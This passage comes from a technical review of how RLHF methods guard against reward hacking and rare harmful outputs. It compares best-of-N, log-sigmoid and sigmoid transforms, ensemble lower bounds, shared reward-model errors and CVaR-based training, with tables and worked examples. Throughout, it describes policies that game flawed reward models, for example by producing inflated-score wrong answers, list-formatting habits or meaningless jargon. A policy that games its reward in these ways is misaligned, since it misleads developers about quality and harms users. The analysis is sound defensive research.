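Best-of-N is the simplest setting for comparing the two kinds of risk aversion because it involves no training and no KL penalty. In this setting, reward hacking appears as accuracy that rises at first and then falls as $N$ grows. A larger set of responses is more likely to include one with a badly inflated score.

With only one reward model, a concave transform can't protect against reward hacking, because a strictly increasing function, even one that is almost flat at the top, never changes which response scores highest. A hard ceiling is an exception because it isn't strictly increasing. If every score above 5 counts as 5, the responses above the ceiling tie, and a random choice among them no longer favours the most inflated score.

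An uncertainty penalty can change which response the system chooses. If the system subtracts the uncertainty from the score, a response with a score of 8 and an uncertainty of 6 ranks below one with a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 1.

### Choosing from 512 responses

Yu and colleagues tested their penalty for unfamiliar responses in this setting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, generated up to 512 responses to each question, and they counted a response as good only if its answer was correct. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics with more steps) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics). They trained the error predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks also test whether it works on new kinds of prompt.

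| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, best value of $N$ | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model alone, $N = 512$ | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, $N = 512$ | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, $N = 512$ | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

At $N = 512$, the penalty improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, it more than recovered the accuracy lost to reward hacking. On the other two, it recovered only part of the loss, and anyone who knew the best value of $N$ would have got higher accuracy by using that value without the penalty. The penalty did not need a finely tuned weight to help. In a separate sweep on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% with a weight of 0.4 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

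The most informative result is the 22.1% accuracy from using the penalty alone. In that case the reward model's score plays no part in the choice, and the system returns whichever response the predictor found most typical. Adding the score back halves the accuracy. A score unrelated to correctness would give the same accuracy at every $N$, but with this one accuracy fell from 17.3% at its best to 1.7%. Among 512 responses to a hard question, the ones this reward model rated highest were nearly always wrong. Subtracting an uncertainty estimate can't fix such a score, because the result still steers the choice towards wrong answers. The right remedy was to ignore the score, but a developer without an answer key would have had trouble knowing that.

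Yu and colleagues attribute the result to superficial patterns that the reward model learned and that dominate its scores on unfamiliar problems. Their appendices suggest that part of the gain came from removing badly formatted responses. On easy problems, most responses contained the correct answer but some ignored the required format, and the penalty filtered those out. One problem was to find the total debt on a $100 loan at 2% interest a month for three months. The response with a high reward treated the monthly rate as yearly, reached $105, and left out the marker for the final answer. A correct response that used the marker got a low reward. Ignoring the format is a real failure, but a simple check would catch it with less computation.

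The paper also analyses a toy case in which responses are normally distributed vectors and the reward model is right about some of their features and wrong about the rest. As $N$ grows, the penalised choice obtains nearly all the available true reward, while ordinary best-of-N loses a fixed share of it. That share is 29% if quality and error are independent and have equal variance. The true reward of ordinary best-of-N still rises with $N$, so the falls in the table must come from a different kind of error, such as errors that are largest on bad responses.

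### Training with a flat top

A policy trained with a KL penalty responds to the size of score differences as well as their order, so a concave transform does affect it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives how much true reward the optimal policy loses when its scores are wrong. The loss depends on a factor of $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ for each response. An error of one point multiplies a response's weight by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, which is why weakening the KL penalty makes reward hacking so much worse.

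The log-sigmoid is nearly flat for large leads, so it shrinks the error before it enters that exponent. Suppose a response's true score is 5 above the reference response's, but the reward model puts it 8 above. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies the response's weight by about ten trillion when raw scores are used, but by 1.07 with the log-sigmoid.

Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained it with many KL penalty strengths to compare policies at the same divergence from the starting model. At every level of divergence, policies trained on the log-sigmoid won more often than policies trained on raw scores. This was true whether the evaluator was a larger PaLM 2 model or a larger reward model that was not used in training. The second evaluator provides weaker evidence because it learned from the same preference dataset as the reward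 model used in training and may share its errors.

Counts of specific habits are more convincing, since they don't depend on a judge's taste. Policies trained on raw scores for helpfulness increasingly wrote their answers as lists. Those trained for harmlessness kept telling users to talk to a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer. Both habits were much less common with the transform. At equal divergence, the transformed policies also produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. (The same work found gains in best-of-N, but only when adding two transformed scores, a case that the argument about a single reward model doesn't cover.)

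In the 2026 revision of their paper, Fu and colleagues compare more methods on one model, Gemma2-2B. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below are corrected for length, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
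|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Score from a weight-averaged reward model | 60.7% | 4.7 |
| Score rescaled linearly between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
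| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

When asked for slides on the use of chips in aerospace, the policy trained on raw scores produced a stream of impressive technical words with almost no meaning. Training with the log-sigmoid prevented that kind of collapse, but it didn't stop the reward hacking. The win rate of the policy trained this way still declined during training while the reward model's score kept rising.

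That seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, but they matched policies on divergence, whereas Fu and colleagues gave the methods in the table the same very weak KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.005$. A curve's flattening has less effect when $\beta$ is small. At 0.005, moving from 2 to 5 points above the reference still multiplies a response's weight by billions under either the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid, and the incentive to score higher fades only beyond about 5 points. The log-sigmoid also flattened at a higher score because its reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, while the sigmoid's was ordinary responses from that model. Some of the gap between 47.6% and 70.8% may come from this choice of reference rather than the shape of the curve.

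Fu and colleagues found some direct support for flattening the top of the reward range where they did. They converted the reward model's scores into predicted win rates and compared these with the judge's verdicts. The two rose and fell together until the predicted win rate reached about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Above that, a higher score did little to predict whether the judge would prefer the response.

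### The critic and the scale of the scores

Fu and colleagues instead attribute the sigmoid's success mainly to its steadying effect on PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward. The policy learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the critic's prediction. The critic learns by minimising squared errors, so very large rewards make its task harder, and poor predictions make the policy updates too large. In their runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with the sigmoid.

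Their formal argument adds little. It bounds the variance of the return by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor on later rewards. They used $\gamma = 0.999$, which makes the bound a million. A simpler and stronger argument is that a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, while raw scores have no such limit.

The linear rescaling in the table makes it harder to credit curvature for the protection. It maps the running minimum to 0 and the running maximum to 1 along a straight line, and it did nearly as well as the sigmoid. Dividing every score by 20 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by 20. If the scores covered a range of 20 points, the KL penalty of 0.005 would therefore act like one of 0.1 on raw scores. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced hacking with raw scores. Standardising,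 which failed, strengthens the penalty less because it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range.

Part of the sigmoid's advantage probably has the same source, since its slope is never above 0.25. But its shape also seems to matter in longer runs. During a second pass through the training data, win rates fell with linear rescaling and with weight averaging but stayed high with the sigmoid.

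Clipping the reward at one standard deviation above its running mean gave no protection, presumably because that ceiling rises as the policy's scores rise. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce hacking.

If large rewards destabilise the critic, the sigmoid should matter less in training without one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Fu and colleagues compared raw scores with the sigmoid under several algorithms, using a different dataset and judge. With A2C, which also uses a critic, Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of 40% on raw scores and about 74% on the sigmoid. With GRPO, the same model stayed stable on both. On Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to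 52% with raw scores, while with the sigmoid it also fell but ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, with 84% against 81%.

These results fit the critic explanation, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also explain them. Suppose five responses have scores that lead the reference by 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points. The best is 2 points above the group's average in raw score but only 0.002 above it after the sigmoid, so the sigmoid's flat top removes nearly all the incentive to score higher. Dividing by the standard deviation restores most of it, making the best response's reward 1.41 with raw scores and 0.81 with the sigmoid. An experiment without a critic and without this division would separate the two explanations.

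In the same experiments, PPO with raw scores collapsed on two of the four base models, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On a third, Gemma2-2B, the win rate gradually fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The sigmoid prevented all three failures and made little difference on Qwen3-4B, which was stable either way. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is to lengthen the period in which stopping is safe, which is useful because developers can't easily see when to stop if the reward model's score keeps climbing.

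None of this shows how the sigmoid compares with pessimism, because the comparison by Fu and colleagues includes no lower bound. Weight averaging merges five reward models into one by averaging their weights. The merged model gives one score per response and cannot lower that score where the original five would have disagreed, so weight averaging belongs with the mean rule.

### Lower bounds in training

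Early evidence for lower bounds was encouraging. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, both to label the comparisons and to evaluate the final responses. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, then trained five much smaller reward models on the result.

In best-of-N with as many as 12,500 responses, performance didn't decline under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean of the five reward models when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat a single reward model, by about 30% in final score with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced hacking but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the hacking, which reduced performance considerably.

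The labels in this set-up contain random mistakes but no systematic ones, which favours ensembles because the small reward models never learn a bias that the judge doesn't have. Human labellers who prefer confident or flattering answers would pass that preference on to every member of the ensemble.

A newer comparison, which also used a stronger model in place of human judges, is much less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a summarisation task and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often each policy's response beat a human-written one. The unprotected version uses a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

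| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No protection | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Variance penalty, three reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
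| Worst case over the last layer (Zhang and colleagues) | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Weighting by sign robustness | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The variance penalty made summaries worse in all four cases. On AlpacaFarm it helped, but only by keeping the policy near its starting level. The three reward models in the ensemble were smaller than the single model they were compared with, to keep the total size similar, which could explain some of the shortfall. Size can't explain all of it, because larger reward models in the ensemble didn't help the smallest policy. Four of the six figures for the variance penalty also come from a single run. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that penalising disagreement is a safe default.

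The method in the last row starts from a different question. In GRPO, a response's advantage is the amount by which its score exceeds the group's average. If the advantage is positive, training makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Ono and colleagues argue that the damage comes mostly from advantages with the wrong sign. For each response, they compute how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before the sign flipped:

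$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the response's feature vector in the reward model, and $\bar h$ is the group's average. A small advantage on a response with unusual features is fragile. The method then replaces each advantage with the worst value it could take if the last layer's weights changed by up to $\epsilon$.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.25$ and a response's features lie a distance of 4 from the average. An advantage of 2 shrinks to 1, and an advantage of −2 shrinks to −1. Like the RAPO algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues, this treats an uncertain score as weak evidence in either direction, whereas a lower bound would lower both advantages. But the method doesn't stop at zero, so an advantage of 0.5 becomes −0.5, and one of −0.5 becomes 0.5. It sets $\epsilon$ so that the advantages of a chosen fraction of responses in each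 batch change sign, and in some experiments that fraction was 40%. Making a below-average response more likely because its score is uncertain seems hard to justify, and it would be useful to know how well the method does when it stops at zero.

It still worked well, with the best result in five of the six columns. In the other column, for Qwen2.5 1.5B summaries, a method that changes how the reward model itself learns did best, at 78.3%. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses stayed near 60% during training, while without protection it fell towards 50%, which is no better than chance. The KL penalty was still necessary, because at $\beta = 0.001$ the true reward collapsed with or without the method. A caution for the whole table is that Ono and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to choose every method's settings, which developers can't do as freely when the judges are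 people. They did not test a concave transform.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Ensembles of reward models depend on their members making different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and reduced it more when the members came from different pretraining runs, but some hacks survived because every member rewarded them. If all the members overrate formulaic answers, for example, adding more members with the same bias won't produce disagreement about those answers.

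Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, without this problem, training on the mean of $n$ reward models would approach the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They assume that the reward models are independent draws from a training process whose errors average to zero on every response. The theorem covers only the mean, so it doesn't support taking a lower bound instead.

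Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption of independence. If each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two members have correlation $\rho$ on average, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five ensemble members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 leaves $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$ of a single member's error variance, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. This reduces the variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent members would. At the same correlation, adding more members cannot bring the fraction below 0.6.

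Averaging several reward models has a small effect on best-of-N. If 16 responses are equally good, a single reward model overrates the winner by 1.77 standard deviations on average. The mean of five correlated reward models overrates it by 1.46, and the mean of infinitely many by 1.37. Searching through 40 responses instead of 16 cancels the benefit of using five reward models instead of one.

The members' scores don't contain enough information to measure the shared error and subtract it. Afrin and Shihab prove this by writing each member's score as the response's quality plus that member's error. Adding any amount $h$ to the quality and subtracting $h$ from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if five reward models each give a response a score of 6, its true reward could be 6, or it could be 1 with a shared error of 5, and no calculation on the five scores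 can distinguish these cases.

The same applies to averages over many responses. With five members, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the variance among the members' scores averages 0.32, and the error of their mean has a variance of 0.68. Five members with independent errors of variance 0.4 would disagree by the same amount, but the error of their mean would have a variance of 0.08. A penalty computed from disagreement would be the same in both cases, although the risk is more than eight times as large in the first.

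Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores doesn't protect against errors they share, because a shared error raises the minimum as much as the mean. In a small test, Afrin and Shihab had a weak language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions, then used five reward models to choose among them. Only 44 of the questions had at least one correct answer. The minimum and the variance penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 questions, the plain mean for 12, and the best single reward model for 9. With so few usable questions, the test can't rule out a modest benefit from pessimism, but it shows no sign of a large one.

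Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble, such as new human ratings or an exact check of the answer. Noise in that information can look like a shared error. For example, if another reward model serves as the standard and underrates a response, all the members appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards with independent errors removes this distortion, and they derive a guaranteed limit on the damage that a search can do. When they tested this on mathematics questions with 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

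Some protections don't depend on disagreement between reward models. The penalty of Yu and colleagues measures how unusual a response's features are, so it can catch an error that every reward model makes on an unusual response. It would probably miss a shared error on familiar material, such as overrating flattery, which is common in ordinary responses. A fixed flat top limits the gain from any error that lifts a response well above the reference, however many reward models make it. If five reward models all overrate the dangerous painkiller dose by five points, the minimum, the mean and the variance penalty all leave it two points above the correct answer, but the log-sigmoid limits the damage as much as it does with one reward model.

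## Protection against rare harmful outputs

Ordinary training does little to prevent rare terrible answers because it maximises average reward, so many good responses can make up for them. A limit on average harm has the same weakness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Suppose the limit is zero, harmless responses score −1 and harmful ones score 50. The policy can then be harmful about 2% of the time. If training makes the harmless responses safer, so that they score −2, the same limit allows harmful responses almost 4% of the time. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object to Safe RLHF on these grounds and train on the worst outcomes instead.

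### CVaR and its threshold

The risk-averse objective is based on CVaR, the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses. Suppose every response scores 0, except that one in 10,000 scores −10. The mean is −0.001, close to the 0 of a policy that never fails. Among 10,000 responses, the worst 1% are the harmful one and 99 ordinary ones, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is $-10/100 = -0.1$. The harmful response therefore counts 100 times as much as it does in the mean. This factor can never exceed $1/\alpha$.

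Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent form with an adjustable threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $Z$ is the score and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A response that scores above the threshold $\eta$ counts as $\eta$, and one that scores below it counts as $\eta$ minus $1/\alpha$ points for every point of shortfall. The best threshold is the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses from the rest. In the example it is 0, which gives $0 - 100 \times 0.001 = -0.1$.

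For a fixed $\eta$, the expression in braces is the average of a concave transform that rises with slope $1/\alpha$ up to $\eta$ and is flat above it. CVaR is therefore a concave transform with a movable kink. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies this to diffusion models. Once $\eta$ is fixed, risk-averse alignment becomes ordinary alignment with a modified cost, so the only extra work is a search over $\eta$. The method also mixes CVaR with the plain average, which keeps the slope positive above the kink. With equal weights and $\alpha = 0.2$, the slope is 3 below the kink and 0.5 above it.

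The log-sigmoid's slope never exceeds one, so CVaR can push much harder against bad answers at the same $\beta$. In the painkiller question, with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the dangerous answer's three-point shortfall counts as 15 points. Its frequency falls to about 1 in 320 million, compared with 1 in 2,000 for training on the average. (This calculation subtracts the KL penalty after taking the CVaR. Liu and colleagues subtract each response's share of the penalty first, which changes the numbers.)

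The moving kink also removes the need for a reference response. If every score for a prompt rises by five points, so does the threshold, and the best policy stays the same. The drawback is that every prompt has a worst fifth, even if none of its responses are bad. For the model whose birthday poems are half plain, scoring 5, and half ornate, scoring 8, the plain poems fill the worst fifth, so training at $\alpha = 0.2$ with $\beta = 1$ would reduce them to about 1 in 3 million poems. Training with the log-sigmoid would leave both kinds about equally common.

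### Training on the worst part of each batch

Chaudhary and colleagues ran an early test of a method they call risk-averse RLHF. It generates a batch of 128 responses, each to a prompt from the training data, and updates the policy only on the lowest-scoring ones. Training uses the whole batch for the first 30 rounds so that the policy can learn what a good response looks like, then gradually shrinks the selection to the worst 40% for film reviews and the worst 20% for online comments. Those final fractions apply only to the last 5% of training, so most of the run is less risk-averse than the stated $\alpha$ suggests.

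GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews as positively as possible and to continue text from two toxicity datasets without being toxic. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, did only the film-review task, with batches of eight. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts; higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
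| Positive reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Non-toxic comments (Jigsaw), GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Non-toxic web text (RealToxicityPrompts), GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between the three training seeds. The GPT-2 review result is less certain, because the two averages have standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The GPT-J result comes from one seed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed piece of text, rose slightly on the reviews, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J.

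Risk aversion probably doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the average over all prompts also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J. A method that gives up some average quality to protect the tail shouldn't beat ordinary training on the average, unless ordinary training stopped short of its optimum or stayed closer to the starting model. Changing the final fraction from 40% to 20% likewise raised GPT-2's average review score from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did for the log-sigmoid, would show how much of the gain comes from moving further from the starting model.

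The tail in these experiments also pools responses to different prompts, so it partly reflects how hard the prompts are. If a quarter of the prompts are so hostile that even the best continuation scores −5, they fill the worst 20% by themselves. A dangerous answer that scores −3 on an easy prompt is then above the threshold, so it is left out of training. The evaluation has the same gap, because it averages over the worst prompts and wouldn't reveal one terrible response to an ordinary prompt.

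Higher scores don't always mean more sensible writing either. One review called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the sentiment score from −2.99 to 0.69.

### A separate tail for each prompt

Liu and colleagues avoid pooling by taking the worst fraction of responses to each prompt and then averaging across prompts. A small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ from the prompt and $\alpha$. They also make $\alpha$ an input to the policy, so users can ask for more or less caution without retraining. Another small network uses $\alpha$ to mix five sets of weights added to the model.

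They trained this policy at five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. Their Safe-RLHF task uses prompts from the Safe-RLHF project and scores responses only on harmlessness. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model. The fixed-$\alpha$ policies use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

| Policy | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
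| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained at $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training at $\alpha = 0.9$, which is close to training on the average, left the worst 20% of responses about three points lower than training at 0.1 did. The adjustable policy matched the most cautious fixed one. Its setting affected its score on the worst 20%, which was 8.55 at $\alpha = 0.16$ and 6.12 at 0.46.

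The more cautious policy, trained at 0.1, did better in both columns of this table. But the task doesn't measure helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request could score well. On film reviews, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the average of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the average of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79.

Liu and colleagues also had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. At $\alpha = 0.2$ on the Safe-RLHF task, the adjustable policy lost to a policy trained for that level 56% of the time, and to the best policy trained at another level 42% of the time. This supports the adjustable design, but it is little evidence on whether CVaR beats ordinary training, because the comparison included no policy trained on the average.

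Liu and colleagues report the same Safe-RLHF tests for two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All 20 scores for the fixed-$\alpha$ policies are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and those for Llama are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Separate training runs on such different models would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The larger models' results shouldn't count as independent evidence until someone explains the pattern or repeats the experiments, and the small-model results need replication too.

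### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

Other recent methods keep Safe RLHF's separate cost model but replace its limit on average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new policy's costs with the reference policy's at every quantile, for example the median response with the median response and the worst 1% with the worst 1%. The improvements must add up to at least a set amount. Developers can weight the quantiles, and putting all the weight on the worst ones gives a limit based on CVaR.

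The requirement counts improvements but ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose every response from the reference policy costs 0, and the new policy's responses cost −11 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 10.89, enough to meet the limit of 10 used in the experiments. The average cost is −0.89, so the policy would fail the matching Safe RLHF limit of −10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the amount that other quantiles worsen, and report that this worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training. Weighting only the worst tenth helps, but improvements can still offset failures within that tenth.

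In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the CVaR version gave safe responses 97% of the time according to its own cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher and its tail cost lower, as expected from a method that mainly targets the tail. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, at 92%. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4o-mini, an outside judge, compared responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. It preferred the CVaR version 29% of the time and Safe RLHF 25%, and rated the rest as ties. The CVaR version was also less helpful according to the reward model.

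(An earlier method from some of the same researchers, HC-RLHF, makes the limit on average cost hold with high probability. That guards against misjudging the average from a limited sample, but good responses can still offset bad ones.)

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, apply risk measures to a different kind of training, in which a policy tries to produce responses that a preference model ranks above an opponent's. They note that a policy with a good average win rate may occasionally produce catastrophic outputs. Their main method, however, applies the risk measure to variation in the opponent's responses. It gives each of the policy's own responses a risk-averse win rate, then averages these win rates as usual.

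That does little to prevent the policy's own rare catastrophic outputs. Suppose the opponent answers well 99% of the time and terribly otherwise, and equally good answers tie. A good answer's win rate exceeds a terrible answer's by 0.5 whether the method uses the average or the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, so CVaR doesn't penalize the terrible answer any more than the average does. The general framework also allows risk aversion across groups, such as annotators or types of harm, which would lower the value of a response that does badly with one group. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety win rates with no significant loss in preference win rates, but those gains probably don't come from weighting the policy's own rare failures more heavily.

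### Harms that training never samples

All methods that train on sampled responses can act on a harm only when it appears in a sample. If a policy produces a harmful response once in 10,000 times, a batch of 128 responses has only a 1.3% chance of containing one. A full run of risk-averse RLHF on film reviews uses 194 such batches, or about 25,000 responses, so the harm would appear two or three times. Each time, a final $\alpha$ of 0.4 would multiply the harmful response's weight by at most 2.5.

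Liu and colleagues sample more, drawing 32 responses to each of eight prompts in each of 10,000 rounds. About 256 of these 2.56 million responses would show the harm. But 99.7% of the groups of 32 would contain no example of it, so training would treat the worst ordinary responses in those groups as the tail.

Lowering $\alpha$ doesn't solve this. With 32 responses, any $\alpha$ below $1/32$ leaves only the worst response, which is nearly always an ordinary bad one. Training on ordinary bad responses may still reduce rare terrible ones if they have something in common, as mild and severe insults do. There is less reason to expect this for a wrong painkiller dose, because a policy can become more polite and better organised without getting the dose right.

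Rare harms are also hard to measure. If a test finds no harm in $n$ independent responses, one can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless responses. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a harmful response that scored 20 points below the rest of the tail and occurred once in 10,000 responses would lower the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ by only 0.01. Their result for the adjustable policy varied much more than that across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

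A better approach is to sample harms more often than they occur in use. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted their gradual schedule from CeSoR, a method that also deliberately samples difficult conditions. For language models, developers can do the equivalent by training on prompts that tend to provoke harm. For rare mistakes on ordinary prompts, they could instead sample from an altered policy that makes the mistake once in 100 outputs, then give each mistake a hundredth of the weight to correct for the extra frequency. A batch of 128 outputs would then contain at least one such mistake 72% of the time. But developers can only build such a policy for a mistake they have already thought of.

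### Harms that the scorer misses

Sampling a harmful response doesn't help unless the scorer rates it as harmful. Liu and colleagues concede that training can exploit flaws in their reward and cost models, and that apparent safety gains may be superficial. They suggest having people score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst ratings, but haven't done so.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes two faults in Safe RLHF's cost model. Because the model learns from comparisons, it can rate a safe response as unsafe for being slightly more harmful than another safe one. Its scores also depend more on alarming keywords than on a response's meaning. The paper proposes training the cost model instead on labels that mark each response as harmful or harmless. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model by Safe RLHF's procedure, so their limit on tail cost may partly restrict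 alarming words rather than harm.

Scorers can also understate how harmful the worst outputs are. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares two sets of toxicity scores for responses from LLaMA 2 7B. One toxicity classifier stands in for human raters, and a fine-tuned version of it serves as the machine scorer. The stand-in gives more very high toxicity scores than the machine scorer does. A CVaR computed from the machine's scores would therefore understate the risk, and this error would matter more than it would for an average, because CVaR depends only on the tail.

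If the scorer rates the dangerous painkiller answer two points above the correct one, the correct answers become the low-scoring tail. To improve the worst fifth of scores, the policy must give the dangerous dose more than 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the KL penalty for such a large change outweighs the gain in score, so the policy still gives the dangerous dose only 1% of the time, which is better than the 7% that results from training on the average score. With $\beta = 0.25$, the gain outweighs the penalty, and the policy gives the dangerous dose almost every time.

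### When pessimism helps

Pessimism about the reward model makes a harmful response less frequent only if the estimated uncertainty about that response's score is above zero. The table shows four cases for the painkiller question, with $\beta = 1$ and no uncertainty about the correct answer's score. It gives the dangerous answer's score relative to the correct answer's, and pessimism subtracts the estimated uncertainty from that score.

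| The reward model's score for the dangerous answer | Estimated uncertainty | Frequency without pessimism | Frequency with pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, correct | 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| −3, correct | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| +2, wrong | 5 | 7% | 1 in 2,000 |
| +2, wrong | 0 | 7% | 7% |

In the first row, the reward model correctly scores the answer as bad, with no uncertainty, so pessimism subtracts nothing. The remaining risk is output variability, which CVaR or a smaller $\beta$ would reduce. In the last row, the score is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is still zero, as with a shared error, so pessimism changes nothing.

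The cases in the middle rows may be common in practice, because responses that a policy seldom produces are also likely to be scarce in the comparison data. Reward models trained on little relevant data may well give different scores to detailed instructions for making a poison. A wrong painkiller dose is harder to catch, because it can differ from the right one by a single digit in a sentence that looks like thousands of others in the data. Neither an ensemble nor a penalty for unfamiliar responses is sure to flag it.

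## Using both at once

Caution about output variability and pessimism about the reward model protect against different failures, so developers may want both. The table compares an example of the first, the log-sigmoid, with examples of the second, a variance penalty or minimum over an ensemble of reward models.

| Failure | Log-sigmoid | Variance penalty or minimum |
|---|---|---|
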